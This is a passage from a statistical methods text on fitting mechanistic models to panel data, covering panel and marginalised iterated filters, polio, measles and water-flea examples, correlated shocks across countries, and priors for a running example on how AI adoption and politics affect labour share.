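A panel consists of several related series that the analyst fits together. Bretó, Ionides and King (2018), in *Panel data analysis via mechanistic models*, call each series a unit. They distinguish shared parameters $\phi$, which have the same value in every unit, from unit-specific parameters $\psi_u$. If the $U$ units do not influence one another, the likelihood of the panel is the product

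$$L(\phi, \psi_1, \dots, \psi_U) = \prod_{u=1}^{U} L_u(\phi, \psi_u).$$

In the running example, 30 countries with two indicators each supply 2,400 figures over 40 years. If every country has its own ten unknowns, there are 300 unknowns and still only eight figures per unknown. If the countries share $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ but keep their own noise levels and starting states, there are 184 unknowns, and data from all 30 countries help to estimate $\beta$.

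Sharing a parameter across places can greatly narrow its estimate, as work on polio shows. An earlier study fitted a model separately to monthly reports of paralysis from each of 48 US states and Washington, D.C. Its best estimates of the share of infections that doctors reported ranged from 0.25% to 3%, with wide intervals. Bretó and colleagues fitted a similar model to all 49 series with one shared reporting rate and got a 95% interval of 1.6% to 2.0%, which agreed with outside estimates of how often the infection caused paralysis. A shared rate was plausible because it depended largely on biology, but there is no comparable reason why politics should affect wages equally strongly in Denmark and Brazil.

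Random effects are a compromise in which each country has its own $\beta$, but the model treats these values as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread. Bretó and colleagues consider this appropriate when each series is very short. In one of their examples, 882 men reported their number of sexual contacts in four consecutive half-years. The model had six shared parameters and treated the differences between the men as random.

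The gain for $\beta$ depends on how much its true value varies across countries. If the standard deviation of the true values is 0.1, using 30 independent countries reduces the standard error for any one country from 0.50 to about 0.13. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error for a single country, such as the United States, falls only to 0.36, even though the average across countries has a standard error of about 0.13.

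### Filtering one country after another

A single particle filter that tracked all 30 countries together would collapse. The panel iterated filter of Bretó and colleagues avoids this by taking the countries in turn:

1. Give every particle values for the shared parameters and for each country's own parameters.
2. Run the first country's 40 years as in IF2, with random steps in the shared parameters and in that country's own.
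3. Discard the states, keep the surviving parameter values, and continue with the next country.
4. After the last country, shrink the random steps and return to the first.

The algorithm in effect joins the series end to end into one series of 1,200 years, so the convergence theorem for IF2 still applies. However, the shared parameters need smaller steps. With steps of 0.02, a country's own parameters move by a standard deviation of about 0.13 per pass, but the shared parameters move by 0.69 because they take a step in every year of every country. Dividing the shared steps by $\sqrt{30}$, about 5.5, brings the movement back to 0.13.

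A second problem is parameter depletion. Resampling copies or drops whole particles, including their values for countries that the filter has not reached yet. In each pass, the thirtieth country's parameters go through 1,160 rounds of resampling before the filter reaches any data that depend on them. By then, resampling on other countries' data has removed most of their distinct values.

Wheeler, Abkemeier and Ionides remove this problem in *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization*. Their marginalised panel iterated filter resamples only the shared parameters and those of the country it is filtering, and leaves the other countries' values in place. This breaks the link between a particle's shared values and its values for the other countries, so the algorithm loses some information about which combinations fit well.

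They prove that when the likelihood has a normal shape, the algorithm without random steps still converges to the exact maximum, provided that shared and unit-specific parameters are not too strongly correlated. For $U$ units whose likelihoods are equally precise about both kinds of parameter, it is enough for the correlation to be below

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{U}\,(1 + 1/U)},$$

which is about 0.35 for 30 countries. The recovery rate $\rho$ and a country's measurement noise $\tau_P$ might exceed this, because both make changes in the democracy score tend to reverse. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and no proof yet covers general nonlinear models.

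Wheeler and co-workers compared the marginalised and ordinary algorithms on data simulated from population models with 5 to 2,500 units and 20, 50 or 100 observations per unit. They ran 50 searches with each algorithm, and the best marginalised search always reached a higher likelihood than the best ordinary one. In large panels, even the worst marginalised search often beat the best ordinary one.

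They then fitted a model with 12 parameters per town to weekly measles reports from 20 UK towns between 1950 and 1964. Three versions of the model shared different subsets of these parameters across towns. Each algorithm ran 36 searches of 200 passes with 500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles; 500 proved too few. In the two versions with little sharing, the marginalised filter's best log-likelihoods were 70 to 105 units higher than the other algorithm's, or four to five units per town. The advantage was about half as large in the version that shared the most, and the two algorithms are identical if every parameter is shared.

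The improvement is large, but each town had more than 700 weekly counts. The test shows that the algorithm searches well when there are many parameters, but it does not show how much one can learn from 40 annual figures per unit.

Panels also require a small change in evaluating the likelihood, which is to average the particle filter estimates for each unit before multiplying across units. In *panelPomp*, Bretó, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) ran ten particle filters on a simulated panel of 50 units whose exact log-likelihood was 2,068.2. Averaging the ten likelihoods of the whole panel gave a log-likelihood of 2,065.4, with a standard error of only 0.5. Averaging by unit first gave 2,068.5, with a standard error of 1.1. Averaging by unit works better because a run with a poor estimate for one unit can still contribute good estimates for others.

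### Eight buckets with four species

The experiment in *Mechanistic models for panel data* is closer to the problem of very short series. Eight buckets each contained two species of water flea, one native to North America and one invasive, along with an alga they ate and a fungal parasite that killed them. Researchers sampled each bucket ten times in 52 days. The fit used four counts per sample, 320 in all, to estimate 26 parameters.

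The model had a log-likelihood of −881, compared with −933 for the best simple benchmark and −2,483 for an earlier model without process noise. The buckets developed quite differently, but process noise was enough to explain this without separate parameters for each bucket. Giving each bucket its own birth rates raised the log-likelihood by 11 units for 14 extra parameters, which is too little to improve the AIC. The ordinary panel filter had put this larger model at −885. A model's maximum likelihood cannot be lower than that of a smaller model it contains, so the search had failed, and only the marginalised version of the filter found the improvement.

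Pooling did not make every parameter estimable. The interval for the invasive species' birth rate had no upper limit, and the interval for its feeding rate reached zero. Their product, which determines how fast the population grows, was between 0.045 and 0.069. Both rates were easier to estimate in simpler treatments with fewer interacting species, so variety among the units can be more useful than extra copies of the same unit. To separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$, an analyst would want some countries where politics changed while the labour share held steady, and others where the labour share changed while politics held steady.

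### When countries share the same shocks

The product formula for the panel likelihood assumes that each country's random changes are independent of the others'. If $n$ countries each give an estimate of $\beta$ with standard error $s$, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation $r$, their average has standard error

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}}.$$

The table uses $s = 0.50$ and assumes that all countries have the same true $\beta$.

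| Countries | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Thirty independent countries would make a coupling of 0.5 unmistakable. With a correlation of 0.3 between countries, the thirty provide about as much information as three independent ones, and the chance of detecting the coupling is only 42%. Adding more countries hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below $0.50\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.27.

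A panel model that ignores the correlation still gives a standard error of 0.09. Its nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value only 47% of the time. If politics had no effect on the economy, the analyst would falsely detect an effect in more than half of such studies.

Studies that compare countries have often had this problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated unrelated variables for 236 nations. When nearby nations strongly resembled each other on both variables, ordinary regressions found a false relationship up to 77% of the time. Controlling for latitude or longitude still left a false positive rate above 50%. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics, and half were compatible with no association after they controlled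 for geographic and linguistic proximity.

Those studies compared levels across countries, while the running example follows changes within each country. Lasting differences between regions such as Scandinavia and Latin America therefore matter less, but shocks that affect every country in the same year are still a problem.

Shocks shared between countries matter more for some parameters than for others. For a regression with errors that are independent over time, the correlation between two countries' estimates is roughly the correlation of their shocks multiplied by the correlation of the explanatory variable. Political histories differ, so the estimates of $\beta$ are less correlated than the shocks. If shocks correlate at 0.5 and political responsiveness at 0.6, the estimates of $\beta$ correlate at about 0.3. For the effect of AI, $\alpha$, the explanatory variable $A$ rises almost everywhere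 at once, because a few firms supply the leading models and release them in many countries at about the same time. The estimates of $\alpha$ therefore correlate nearly as strongly as the shocks.

AI can also create the shared shocks. The model assumes that AI's effect is exactly $\alpha A$. If a new generation of AI systems replaces more workers at the same level of adoption, the extra loss enters the process noise of every country in the same year.

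With data to 2027 from one country, the standard error of $\alpha$ is 0.08 under ideal conditions. Thirty countries with the same path of AI adoption would reduce it to 0.015 if their shocks were independent, but only to 0.045 if the shocks had a correlation of 0.3. An effect of 0.05 would be obvious with independent shocks but would have a 20% chance of detection with correlated ones.

The standard way to account for anything that affects all countries equally is to add a separate effect for each year. These year effects also absorb the average rise of AI, leaving only differences in adoption between countries to estimate $\alpha$. If each country's AI use is a fixed multiple of the average, and these multiples have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.05, no better than before. The year effects would also absorb any harm that AI does to all countries equally.

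Shared shocks need not affect countries equally either. *Optimal Estimation Methodologies for Panel Data Regression Models* (2023) describes unequal effects as more realistic for technology shocks, oil prices and financial crises. A model can include a hidden global shock with a different strength in each country, but this makes the countries' hidden states depend on one another, so filtering each country separately no longer gives the right likelihood. In *An iterated block particle filter for inference on coupled dynamic systems*, Ionides, Ning and Wheeler (2022) present an algorithm for interacting units with both shared and unit-specific parameters, and apply it to measles in 20 towns. The algorithm is meant for systems with strong dependence over time within each unit and relatively weak links between units, but a worldwide AI shock would link countries strongly.

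The buckets avoided most of this trouble. No animal moved between them, and the researchers controlled the temperature, light and food. They also ran buckets without the parasite, so a disturbance that affected the whole room would have shown up there too. Nobody can withhold AI from 15 randomly chosen countries, so the nearest substitute is a difference in adoption unrelated to a country's economy or politics, such as a delay caused by a translation problem. Such cases are probably rare and short-lived.

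### Published uncertainty and more frequent figures

In the ecological simulations, fixing the measurement noise helped more than lengthening the series. The analyst can fix the measurement noise here too, taking $\tau_E$ from past revisions and $\tau_P$ from V-Dem's intervals.

However, the published uncertainty may not be the kind that the model needs. Suppose a democracy score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and successive errors correlate at 0.8 because the same experts repeat their judgements. The error in a yearly change then has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A model that assumes independent errors of 2 points would use 2.8 instead and treat real changes as noise. The analyst can add a hidden state for the persistent error, which requires another parameter, or at least refit the model with half and double the published standard deviation.

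Even perfect measurement of the labour share would reduce the standard deviation of its yearly changes only from about 1.0 point to 0.9, because the economy's real fluctuations would remain.

Quarterly or monthly figures look like an easy way to lengthen the series, but they add little information about slow change. If yearly process noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, independent quarterly noise has standard deviation $\sigma/2$. Forty years contain 160 quarters, so the average quarterly change has a standard error of $(\sigma/2)/\sqrt{160}$. Multiplying by four to get the average yearly change gives

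$$4 \times \frac{\sigma/2}{\sqrt{160}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{40}},$$

exactly the standard error from 40 annual figures. The same holds approximately for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because AI adoption and political responsiveness change slowly.

More frequent figures do help to estimate the size of the process noise. With exact measurements, 160 quarterly changes determine it about twice as precisely as 40 yearly ones. Quarterly figures could also reveal a rapid response to a dated event, such as the release of a much better model. But they have seasonal patterns, which need extra parameters.

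### Fixing parameters instead of estimating them

Fixing a parameter narrows the intervals of the parameters whose estimates are correlated with its own. If the estimates of $\beta$ and the recovery rate $\rho$ have a correlation of 0.9, fixing $\rho$ reduces the standard error of $\beta$ from 0.50 to $0.50\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 0.22. But if the chosen value of $\rho$ is wrong by one of its own standard errors, the estimate of $\beta$ shifts by 0.45, about twice the new standard error. A stronger correlation increases both the narrowing and the shift caused by a wrong value.

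*Mechanistic models for panel data*, the water flea study, had good grounds for some of its choices. It took the food supply and sampling rate from the experiment's protocol, and the number of spores per infected animal from earlier research. Setting the juvenile feeding rate equal to the adult rate gave a log-likelihood of −881.1, and setting it to a thousandth of the adult rate gave −882.2, a difference too small to choose between them. The researchers had also counted juveniles but left those counts out of the fit. Simulations with the lower rate produced far fewer juveniles than the buckets contained, which supported the higher rate.

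In the running example, an analyst could similarly hold back a third indicator, such as union membership, and check which values of $\rho$ predict it best. Without such a check, reporting $\beta$ for several fixed values of $\rho$ is safer than presenting the narrow interval from one of them.

### Priors from earlier automation and institutional decline

A prior based on history is a softer way to add outside knowledge. The US labour share fell by about 0.013 a year on the logit scale between 1987 and 2019. If automation caused half of this decline, and AI has the same effect once $A$ reaches 0.30, $\alpha$ is about 0.02. An analyst confident in this comparison might choose a normal prior with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.02. With data to 2027, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.019, and the data would supply only 6% of the posterior precision.

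This prior also conflicts with the fit. The main series includes those years too, and the running example sets $A$ to zero in them, so the prior would treat the decline as an effect of automation while the fit would treat the same decline as random noise or politics. Evidence from other countries or earlier periods would avoid the contradiction.

For $\gamma$, the analyst could look at states that began to live on oil revenue instead of taxes. The analyst should select them by the size of the new revenue before looking at the outcomes, so that countries whose governments stayed responsive are included. A prior based on well-known examples of institutional decline would make $\gamma$ too large, because those examples are known for the decline itself.

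The more fundamental objection is that AI may not resemble past automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and many workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. A narrow prior based on past automation assumes that AI will also leave enough such tasks, but much of the analysis is meant to find out whether it will. Oil states are a better comparison for states that stop depending on taxes, but even they needed human soldiers and officials.

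The analyst can widen the prior to allow the effect of AI to differ from the historical one. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.10, the prior standard deviation rises to 0.102 and the posterior standard deviation to 0.063. The data then supply 62% of the precision. Most of the apparent precision under the narrow prior therefore came from the judgement that AI resembles earlier automation, which historical data cannot confirm or refute.

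A mixture prior makes the judgement explicit. It could give 50% probability to the narrow prior and 50% to one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.20, in case the analogy between AI and earlier automation fails. If the data to 2027 gave an estimate of 0.27, equivalent to a loss of about two points of labour share a year at $A = 0.30$, the probability that the analogy had failed would rise from 50% to 95%. If the estimate were 0.10, five times the historical value, that probability would instead fall to 36%, because random variation could easily produce such an estimate even if the analogy held.
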